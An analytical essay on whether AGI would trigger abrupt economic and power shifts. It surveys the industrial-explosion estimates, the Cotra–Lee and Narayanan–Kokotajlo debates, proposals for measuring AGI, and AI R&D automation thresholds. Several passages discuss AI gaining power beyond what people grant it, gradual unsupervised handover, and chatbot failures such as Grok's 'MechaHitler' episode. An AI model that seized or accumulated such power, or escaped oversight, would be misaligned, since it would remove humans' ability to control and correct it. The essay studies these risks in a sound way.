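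Production could also grow faster than the table shows, because companies designed today's methods around human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates growth without the offices and payroll departments that an automated factory wouldn't need, and allows for cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It also allows for a return to older methods, since with cheap robot labour, a steel mill from 1947 that needs fifty workers could be a better investment than one from 2017 that needs five workers and far more machinery. Changes like these could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, although some of the estimates are very uncertain.

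### A slow start

No country currently produces the mix of goods needed to double its output in a year. The United States produces too many services and consumer goods, and too little machinery and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates how quickly that mix could change, starting from the 2017 economy and keeping people's consumption at its current level. In this calculation, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest essential industries to grow, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand.

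| Output of utilities | Factories working today's hours | Emergency capacity, no construction delays |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction delays would raise the 2.4 years in the last column to about four, so in his essay Binder expects electricity generation to double in that time, and then again in another two years. He thinks companies would compete so hard for machinery and builders during the early years that physical goods would become more expensive. Factories might even employ more people than before.

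This schedule is optimistic because the calculation finds the fastest possible path, as if a planner with perfect foresight chose every investment, and assumes that robots can do every job from the first day. But it also assumes no new inventions. Better technology could speed things up, and companies might already have built many robots by the time AGI arrived.

The supply of robots would have to grow very fast. Cotra put the production of humanoids at perhaps 10,000 a year. If that doubled every year, companies would build only 150,000 in the first four years, whereas Binder's calculation has about 20 million by then. Reaching that number would take something like converting the car industry, which already makes tens of millions of vehicles a year from similar parts. Politics could also limit the supply. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that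 the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, and China builds many of the bodies that Western AI might otherwise control.

### If people still have to do one task in 20

Binder thinks the explosion could start before robots can do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is the ceiling of 1/(1 − a) that applies to any partly automated process. He expects someone to work out how to automate the last tasks before production reaches the ceiling. If electricity output kept growing as in the table, there would be about six years to do this in the faster scenario, and nine or ten in the slower one, before output reached 20 times today's level.

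The arithmetic assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task and are in the right place. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be there. The same is true of every remote telephone pole and logging site. An accountant who loses a job in Chicago won't easily take one of these jobs, although AI could at least guide inexperienced workers through an earpiece.

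Jones and Tonetti also treat production as a set of tasks, but they reach much more modest conclusions about growth. They find that past automation helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The growth Binder describes comes from having more machines, even if none of them improve. It therefore requires machines that can do nearly all the work of making other machines, which past automation never achieved.

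### AI that could survive without people

A self-sufficient AI population, which could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died, would need robots to do all of this work, not just most of it. In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In the debate with Lee she stood by the ten-year forecast. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

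Cotra and Lee disagreed first about what holds robots back. Cotra suspected the problem was mostly their brains, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Lee thought the bodies were far from good enough, since human hands are extremely sensitive and human bodies can heal and work for decades.

Lee has also learned from experience that good prototypes can take a long time to spread. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Ten years earlier, Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Lee would allow 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid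 prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

Their other major disagreement was about tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of experienced workers. Lee imagined that everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that chip companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since they can't keep up with demand. She also expected future AI to learn unfamiliar jobs as people do, by reading, practicing and correcting its mistakes.

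Trial and error would work for a fault that shows up in minutes, but it would be very slow if a bad setting ruined chips that took months to make. AI could probably recover the knowledge eventually, but that wouldn't help much if the existing chips and power stations were failing in the meantime.

Cotra thought there were alternatives to robots. A superintelligent AI might direct biological research and produce tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee accepted that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thought it might take decades to develop. Binder's estimates exclude such inventions.

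Cotra and Lee mostly agreed on what would show that her forecast was on track. Both would look for better robots and rapidly rising production, and Lee would look especially at the cost of repairs. Cotra, who guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, also wanted somebody to work out the number and track it as it fell.

Lee's scepticism about self-sufficient AI is compatible with a good deal of industrial growth. He expects companies to use specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and then expand production. By Binder's arithmetic, this would allow production to grow 20- to 100-fold. That growth could come long before AI could survive without people, unless Lee is also right about how long the robots will take to build.

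### A threshold followed by years of building

Physical production also has a criticality threshold. A population of machines can grow without human workers only if each machine helps to make more than one replacement before it wears out. The $30,000 robot that fails after a week does about a sixth of the work needed to pay for its successor, so a population of such robots would die out without outside help. A robot that lasts a year does almost nine times the necessary work, which leaves a large surplus for factories, energy and materials. AGI could raise the number of replacements per robot above one by making existing robots far more useful, but only if they were durable enough and could be repaired without people.

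Here the generation time includes the time it takes to build a factory. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses a simple equation to show how this delay slows growth. Suppose machines produce new machines worth 80% of their own value each year. If each new machine starts contributing immediately, their number doubles in about 10 months. If each takes six months to install, doubling takes 14 months. Making the machines twice as productive would halve the doubling time without the delay, but with the delay it would fall only to eight and a half months.

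So there probably is a threshold in how fast physical production can grow, but AGI alone might not be enough to cross it. Crossing it wouldn't immediately give a country more mines or power stations. In Binder's scenario, electricity generation would then take about four years to double. That is 19% growth a year, far faster than any large modern economy has sustained for long, but slow compared with the software loop if that loop keeps accelerating. AI research might shorten the wait but couldn't eliminate it, since concrete would still need time to harden and the operators of a new chip factory would still have to learn, batch by batch, how to make chips that work.

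## Would the economy and the balance of power change suddenly?

Physical production would probably change slowly at first even after AGI, because factories take years to build. Office work needs no new factories, but Narayanan and Kapoor still expect it to take decades rather than months to change after an AI can do every job people do at a computer. They think most of the obstacles lie in firms, laws and habits, and that a better model does little to remove them.

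### From a new model to a changed economy

They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call developing new AI methods invention, and developing products that use them innovation. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change before they get the full benefit. Narayanan illustrated these stages with electricity and software engineering in his July 2026 keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, which AI as Normal Technology published.

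| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Electromagnetism, alternating current | Language models |
| Products | Electrical machines | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Owners replace the steam engine and change nothing else | Programmers experiment, then develop more careful ways of working |
| Adaptation | New layouts, training, hiring and labour laws | Hardly begun; perhaps software made for a single team |

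A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced it with an electric motor, which saved little. But electric power can go wherever it is needed, so they could eventually rearrange the whole factory around a production line. The economic historian Paul David found that productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF history of industrial revolutions (2025), found that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

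Developers also need the later stages to improve the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played chess against itself and became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars learned in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more situations and so collect more data. That took over two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game and companies could expand each round of testing only a little.

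Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to keep adoption slow where mistakes could do serious harm. A widely sold program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

### Which obstacles would AGI remove?

Narayanan concludes from the history of factories that AI agents won't be "drop-in replacements" for workers. But a new employee can look around a factory and work out how to be useful, which an electric motor can't do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that general AI fits into existing work almost as easily as a human assistant does. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and thinks most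 of this use happened without any decision by their hospitals.

In a September 2025 guide to their views, also from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but most of them may hardly use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The survey that reported 76% presumably asked a different question, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the measured rate depends on what counts as use.

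In the keynote, Narayanan named four barriers to adoption: AI is unreliable, it is hard to connect to existing systems, it lacks the unwritten knowledge of each profession, and regulations often forbid its use. Under the strict definition of AGI, the first three mostly disappear. People who work at computers can be reliable, connect one system to another, and learn unwritten knowledge from colleagues, so an AI that can't do these things isn't yet AGI. These three barriers are good reasons to think that AGI is far off, but not that it would spread slowly once it existed.

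AGI could also do much of the work of adoption. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, redesign procedures, train staff and prepare applications to regulators. But it couldn't make a legislature vote sooner or a disease progress faster in a clinical trial. Narayanan points out that trials can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

He and Kapoor accept a good deal of this, since they agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology. But in the joint statement that Asterisk published, they also said they expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone could build strong AGI so soon than about what it would do.

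### A brilliant beginner

Toby Ord gave a different reason for delay in his interview with Wiblin. He compared an extraordinarily intelligent system, produced in a data centre by recursive self-improvement, to the brightest graduate in the world. It might be the best applicant in journalism, finance or politics, but it would be applying for entry-level jobs. It would never have published a controversial story and dealt with the reaction. Apple wouldn't make a 21-year-old its chief executive, however clever, because the job depends on knowing the company and on relationships built up over years.

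Ord thinks such a system could take from six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. Copies could pool their experience, practise in simulations and learn more from each example than people do. But no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet. In one year, a million copies could gain a million years of office experience but would see only one year of the business cycle.

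Ord's graduate would not yet be AGI by the strict definition, because it couldn't do senior jobs. It would become AGI gradually, at work. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that strong AGI can't come straight out of a laboratory, although Ord allows that the remaining step might take only months in some jobs.

Lags make the change gradual only if they differ between jobs. If every job had a lag of ten years, a jump in ability would cause an equally sudden jump in the economy ten years later. If the lags were spread evenly over Ord's range, AI would reach senior level in about 5% of jobs each year. But if most office jobs were near the six-month end of that range, offices could still change abruptly.

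*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Electrification took decades and left people with plenty of work. If AI took just as long but could eventually do all the work, the economy would still have crossed a threshold.

### Four milestones instead of one

Narayanan's 2025 argument was about AGI in general. In the keynote he divided AGI into four milestones, because he thought people were assuming the first would automatically bring the others. He compared the milestones to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately as they get closer.

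| Milestone | What it would mean | What Narayanan expects |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds its own successor | Possible in a laboratory, perhaps soon in a limited form |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches the range of human thinking, including creativity | Still a very long way off |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | In a sense already here, though its effects will take decades |
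| Superintelligence | AI makes human ability obsolete | Avoidable, if people keep improving by using AI themselves |

He argues that none of the four implies any other. A company could automate its own research without shortening any clinical trials. If models stopped improving today, firms would keep removing the obstacles to using them, so AI would still transform the economy. On this view, no model release could put everyone out of work.

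People who expect a threshold can accept that "none implies another." They need recursive self-improvement only to make the other three much more likely, or to bring them much closer. Narayanan leaves room for this. He defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and in the 2025 guide he and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it.

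The AI Futures Project focuses on this exception. In its scenario, the most important early adopters are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone, and can start using a new model the day it works. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would hardly affect them. In a 2025 debate, Narayanan conceded part of this point, describing AI research as "a purely computational problem", unlike law or medicine.

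Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that progress can continue for long inside a laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* calls this the central difference between the two schools. In *AI 2027*, researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that new methods come from experience with real products. Self-driving cars are again the main example. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. By this argument, self-driving cars took two decades because their software learned inefficiently, and AI researchers might be able to fix that.

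### Could a government hurry the economy along?

In Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025), Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. But Kokotajlo thought that, once superintelligence existed, automating the whole economy would take about a year, not 20 years.

Kokotajlo started from the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft. To gauge how much the best organisations differ from ordinary ones, he guessed that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. If superintelligent managers beat the best human ones by a further factor of three to five, the conversion would take a third to a fifth as long as it did in wartime. A conversion that took four years would then take 10 to 16 months. He assumed that the American government would cut regulations and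 set up special economic zones because it feared losing to China.

Narayanan objected that speeding up one step rarely speeds up the whole. A hospital doesn't become fast because it has a very fast surgeon, and the internet made it easy to look up facts without making knowledge work ten times as productive. He also thought predicting a race could help start one. Kokotajlo said this was his greatest worry about *AI 2027*, but that the companies would make the same argument to the president whether or not he wrote about it.

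Even people who expect AI to transform the economy aren't sure how fast the economy would grow. In a conversation with Erdil, when both were researchers at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett put only a 70% or 80% chance on growth above 30% a year, even if AI were cheap and as good as people at everything. By comparison, growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, so output took more than two decades to double. Barnett expected most of the value to come from huge numbers of AIs doing ordinary jobs, and much less from AI geniuses in laboratories. If he is right, a superintelligent research system could exist for some time before it had a visible effect on the economy.

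### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a sufficiently capable AI must end up in control. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings and depends on what people allow it to use. In their essay on AGI, published in AI as Normal Technology, they apply this distinction to Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Proving theorems and writing good novels are capabilities, but ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that somebody has to grant. A company can give an AI only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and make its actions reversible.

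Kokotajlo agreed that the two can be separated in principle, but expected them to occur together in practice. A company with superintelligent AI could tell the government that China was about to deploy its own, and ask for permission to do the same. He compared the result to a landing by a million aliens, each slightly better than the best human at everything, whose population doubled every six months and would outnumber ours within a few years. Narayanan replied that every part of this was "a choice". Nobody has to let AI run companies or control resources without supervision, and a society that did would already have failed, whether or not the AI behaved well. Kokotajlo largely agreed, which was why he wanted to intervene before anyone built such systems. He thought arguing for caution afterwards would be hopeless, with the president on the other side.

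The evidence is mixed on how cautiously people will adopt AI. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. The self-driving company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. But xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for several hours after an untested update in July 2025, and millions of people kept consulting it once it was back. The AI Futures Project concludes that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption.

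Lawsuits and regulators can punish failures that are visible and have identifiable victims. They do much less about power that people hand over gradually because the AI keeps doing well. If AI makes better investment decisions than a company's directors, nobody has a reason to sue when the directors stop checking its decisions. Narayanan answers that most tasks are more like writing than chess, so unsupervised AI would add only a little efficiency and firms wouldn't take large risks to get it. His confidence about power therefore depends on his view of AI's capability. If AI turned out to be much better than people at running a business, firms would be under much more pressure to let it.

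### What would a few months' lead be worth?

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the many people who expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the others. They argue that a lead can't last because so many people in private companies know how to build AI. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology well than from inventing it. They think the real American advantage is in cloud computing, digital records and workforce training, where China couldn't catch up quickly.

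A short lead matters more if progress is accelerating. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one starting six months after the other. The first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and the returns to research effort, r, are 2. When the follower starts, the leader's software is twice as efficient. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, about 20 months after it began, the follower has completed three, and the leader's software is about a hundred times as efficient. If r were 1, the leader's software would stay twice as efficient as the follower's.

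The follower could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's models or copying its methods, so secrecy matters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that companies can keep secrets for long, but they signed the Asterisk statement that a secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. All the signatories want the public to learn quickly what the latest systems can do.

A leader would also have to turn better software into power before the follower caught up. It couldn't build much in six months, because even in Binder's optimistic scenario, doubling electricity generation takes about four years. So it would have to rely on what it already had, for example by using AI to break into a rival's computers or direct existing weapons. The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin. In the same Wiblin interview, Ord doubts that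 racing to build superintelligence and then using it to dominate or disarm the other side would work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on military power, because their 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI. Ding's finding concerns economic growth, which accumulates over decades. A war can be decided much sooner, and armed forces can adopt a new technology quickly when they have prepared for it. So the balance of power might change suddenly even if the economy changed gradually.

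### How fast is AI spreading now?

From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures aren't comparable because until November 2025 the survey covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and it now covers AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

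The share also depends on whether one surveys firms or individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the 18% with a survey in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

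The polling company Gallup surveys employees about how often they use AI. The 2025 figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the 2026 figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| American employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

If the odds that an employee uses AI daily kept rising at that rate, half of employees would use it daily in about three years and nine in ten in about seven. Seven years is much less than the 40 that factories needed for electricity, but employees can use AI daily without their work being reorganised. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. Gallup infers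 that, for most workers, AI improves productivity within existing ways of working but doesn't lead to new ones.

Business use of AI shows no sign of a sudden jump either. Late in 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were using it, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed.

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict all this, with plenty of early adoption and little adaptation, but Kokotajlo predicts it too. In the Bankless debate he said that AI had spread about as fast as he expected, and that the economy would look much the same until around the time of superintelligence. Because both sides expected this evidence, it can't favour either of them.

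Another problem with the surveys is that they measure how quickly people learn to use a tool, whereas AGI would add workers. We can't tell how fast a firm could hire from how long its staff took to learn spreadsheets. The surveys do provide some evidence about caution, regulation and slow management, which would still matter after AGI, but they don't show how much these obstacles would matter once AI could do the whole job.

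Translation comes closest to a test because AI has been good at it for so long. Narayanan said in the keynote that AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, and that their employment has stayed roughly stable. But his 2025 essay with Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. And an AI that is almost as good as a human translator still leaves errors for people to find, so even translation doesn't show what happens when AI needs no human help.

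## Could anyone tell when AGI had been reached?

Workplace surveys would reveal AGI only after firms had come to rely on it. Noticing it sooner would mean examining the system itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody could recognise AGI that way. In an essay published in AI as Normal Technology, they sort existing definitions of AGI by whether they concern an AI's impact on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests, and argue that each kind has a fatal flaw.

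Definitions of AGI based on its impact can be applied only in hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could simulate the messiness of real jobs well enough to predict whether an AI would outperform people in them. If they are right, we would have to wait decades for firms to adopt an AI before we could say that it had been AGI all along.

Under definitions based on inner workings, an AI counts as AGI only if it understands cause and effect, makes plans and picks up skills as people do. Researchers can hardly observe any of this directly, so they test for behaviour that seems to require it. The best-known such test is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. But developers keep building systems that pass such tests without the humanlike qualities the tests' designers had in mind.

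Most definitions rely on test scores. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, a question about parity between human and machine intelligence depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can train an AI to do well on such exams without making it useful for much else.

Under the strict definition, an AI is AGI if it matches skilled people on every task at a computer. This avoids the first two problems, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has adopted the AI or on how the AI works inside. But evaluators would still have to test the AI's behaviour on a great many tasks.

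### What checking "all tasks" would take

Suppose evaluators draw tasks at random from everything people do at computers, in proportion to the time people spend on each, and an AI completes every one. After 300 successes, they could be 95% confident that it fails at less than 1% of the work. After 3,000, they could be equally confident that it fails at less than 0.1%. No number of successes would show that it fails at nothing, so evaluators could not use such a test to identify the point at which work left to people stops limiting output. This limitation has less practical importance because an AI that could do 99.9% of the work would already allow up to a thousandfold increase in output.

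The longest tasks are the hardest to check. To find out whether an AI can run a two-year project, evaluators would need customers and colleagues who react to its decisions, and the test might take two years. Many long tasks also have no answer key, so experts would have to judge the results and might disagree. A test result may also misrepresent an AI's ability, since the AI could fail because of poor instructions or missing software, or succeed because it saw the answer in training.

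It is much easier to show that a system isn't AGI than to show that it is. A single task that people can do and the system can't is enough to show that it falls short of the strict definition, but even a long list of successes can't quite prove that it qualifies. Sceptics can therefore keep denying that AGI has arrived as long as they can find one more failure, however unimportant.

Whether AI matches humans at AI research would be easier to check than whether it matches them at all digital work. A company could take its human researchers off a project for a few months and see whether progress continued. That would directly test the ability the feedback loop depends on. The experiment would be expensive, though, and a few months might not be long enough to expose a bad choice of research direction.

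### Scoring AGI out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure the distance to AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on human mental tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

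| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
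| Total | 27% | 57% |

Anyone can score an AI by hand, using tasks such as recalling the name of a person it met yesterday. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it couldn't keep learning from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide such gaps. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia. Developers can also disguise a weakness, for example by giving an AI all its old documents at the start of each task so that it seems to remember them.

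*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a way to judge claims about AGI, rates this definition highly in one respect. Psychologists had already settled on the abilities, so nobody can drop the ones that a favourite system lacks. But the definition leaves unclear whether an AI must act on its own initiative or only perform well when prompted.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but up-to-date scores are hard to find. Even *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) uses the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published a year earlier.

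Even a higher score would not settle whether AGI has a threshold effect. Most well-educated adults can't do AI research, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to improve itself. A system that automated all AI research might also lose marks because it couldn't repeat a rhythm by clapping. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They treat "Recursive AI", which carries out all AI R&D without people, as a separate milestone that could come before or after AGI.

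### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a single, very hard test. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls this the Einstein Test.

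The test is clever because examiners know the right answer and the AI can't have memorised it. It also tests for scientific originality, which ordinary exams miss. But almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed, so an AI that failed might still match skilled people at everything they normally do. Passing also wouldn't show that an AI could do other kinds of work, such as managing a budget.

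The test also requires a model trained only on text from before 1911. Far less such text survives than today's models are trained on, and a later editor's footnote could give away the answer. A pass would show that the training method can produce great originality, but people would still have to infer what the same method had done for the model a company sells.

Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Digg reported in November 2026 that he provisionally put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 65%. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so both forecasts could be right.

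Minimal AGI might be easier to recognise than the strict kind, because ordinary tasks are short and most people can judge the results. Evaluators could offer a prize for any digital task that most people can do and the AI can't, and see how long the prize goes unclaimed. They would still have to decide when to stop looking.

### The same models, opposite verdicts

Some people think AGI arrived some time ago. Tyler Cowen and others called o3 AGI in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this wasn't crazy. They imagined a much more competent model of the same design, which would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program and would plausibly satisfy several definitions of AGI. They thought it would still fail badly at many real-world tasks.

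The same argument resumed in February 2026, two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In *AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a programmer called these models "minimum viable AGI", judging them by what he would have expected of AGI in 2018. He wrote that they could reason about new problems, make plans and pursue goals, and that they were flexible enough to make a real attempt at most human tasks. He admitted that they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributed this to their lack of suitable equipment.

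Several readers disagreed. One argued that if a typical person can do even one thing at a computer that an AI can't, the AI is narrow, not general. Another pointed out that the models could do only about 12 hours' worth of human work before needing help and had no good way to keep learning. Others suspected that the programmer was impressed because he used the models for coding, which they did best. The disagreement was partly about facts, but most of those involved had used the same models and differed mainly over what "AGI" should mean.

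One reader borrowed a comparison from Toby Ord, in which hikers climb a mountain whose top is in cloud. The air gets misty, and later they can hardly see. Nobody can say exactly when they entered the cloud, and it doesn't matter, except that at some point they need to rope themselves together. On this view, people should look for the conditions that call for a particular precaution instead of arguing about what to call AGI.

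### A contract that depended on the answer

AI companies also have strong reasons to announce AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these companies have promised it loudly and may owe part of their market value to those promises. For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it another reason.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and it would lose some of its rights once AGI arrived. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would announce AGI too early.

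On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that AGI had been reached. Under the terms that OpenAI published, their revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also have rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Its access to OpenAI's models would last until 2032, whether or not the panel had verified AGI.

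In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two months later they dropped the AGI clause (iClarified, *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity*, 2026). Under the new terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030 (OpenAI, 2026).

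The agreement to use a panel lasted six months. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, then chose fixed dates instead. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AGI makes a poor milestone, but it is weak evidence because the companies were renegotiating other terms at the same time, including OpenAI's freedom to sell its products through Microsoft's competitors.

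### Watching for automated research instead

The feedback loop in AI research may be easier to watch for than AGI. The leading companies already have thresholds for it in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes three of these thresholds.

| Company | Threshold for AI R&D |
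|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| Google DeepMind | A model could significantly accelerate AI development |

OpenAI's "High" threshold would give the earliest warning of the three, because it describes an assistant, which leaves people in charge of the research. Anthropic's would probably come later but still before full automation. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and nothing else changes, AI must take over at least half the work before the same staff can work twice as fast. DeepMind's threshold could come at almost any stage, depending on what counts as significant.

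Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of progress, which is the result that matters most but is hard to measure. Progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Waiting for certainty could also take too long. If software efficiency doubled ten times in 20 months, as in the earlier example with an r of 2, collecting a full year of data would take up more than half of that time.

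Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that could fill some of these gaps. Several track whether people still understand and control the research. Others track how much of the research AI does, and they would change at different stages.

| Measure | What it could detect | When it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | AI could take over more work | Before it does | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
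| How researchers spend their time | People now instruct and check AI instead of doing the work | During automation | Software can't record thinking away from a screen |
| Compute for in-house AI agents | Work has moved from people to AI | During automation | More efficient software can hide the change |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI has begun to supply judgment | Probably late | Staff may play it down |
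| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Software is improving faster | After progress speeds up | Larger training runs can have the same effect |
| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people | Probably very late | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |

The number of researchers could be especially misleading. While a few tasks still require people, those people become more valuable, so a company might hire more of them right up to the threshold. Pay might be a better guide. If a company's research kept speeding up while the pay it offered new researchers collapsed, human labour would probably have stopped being the bottleneck.

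Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures show automation only after it has happened. They also point out that the last step to full automation might be hard to notice. Suppose AI does 95% of the research and people do only the part that sets its direction. When AI learns to do that too, the automated share rises by five percentage points, as it may have done several times before. But if tasks can't replace one another, this last rise removes a ceiling of 20 times the original output, and progress could accelerate dramatically.

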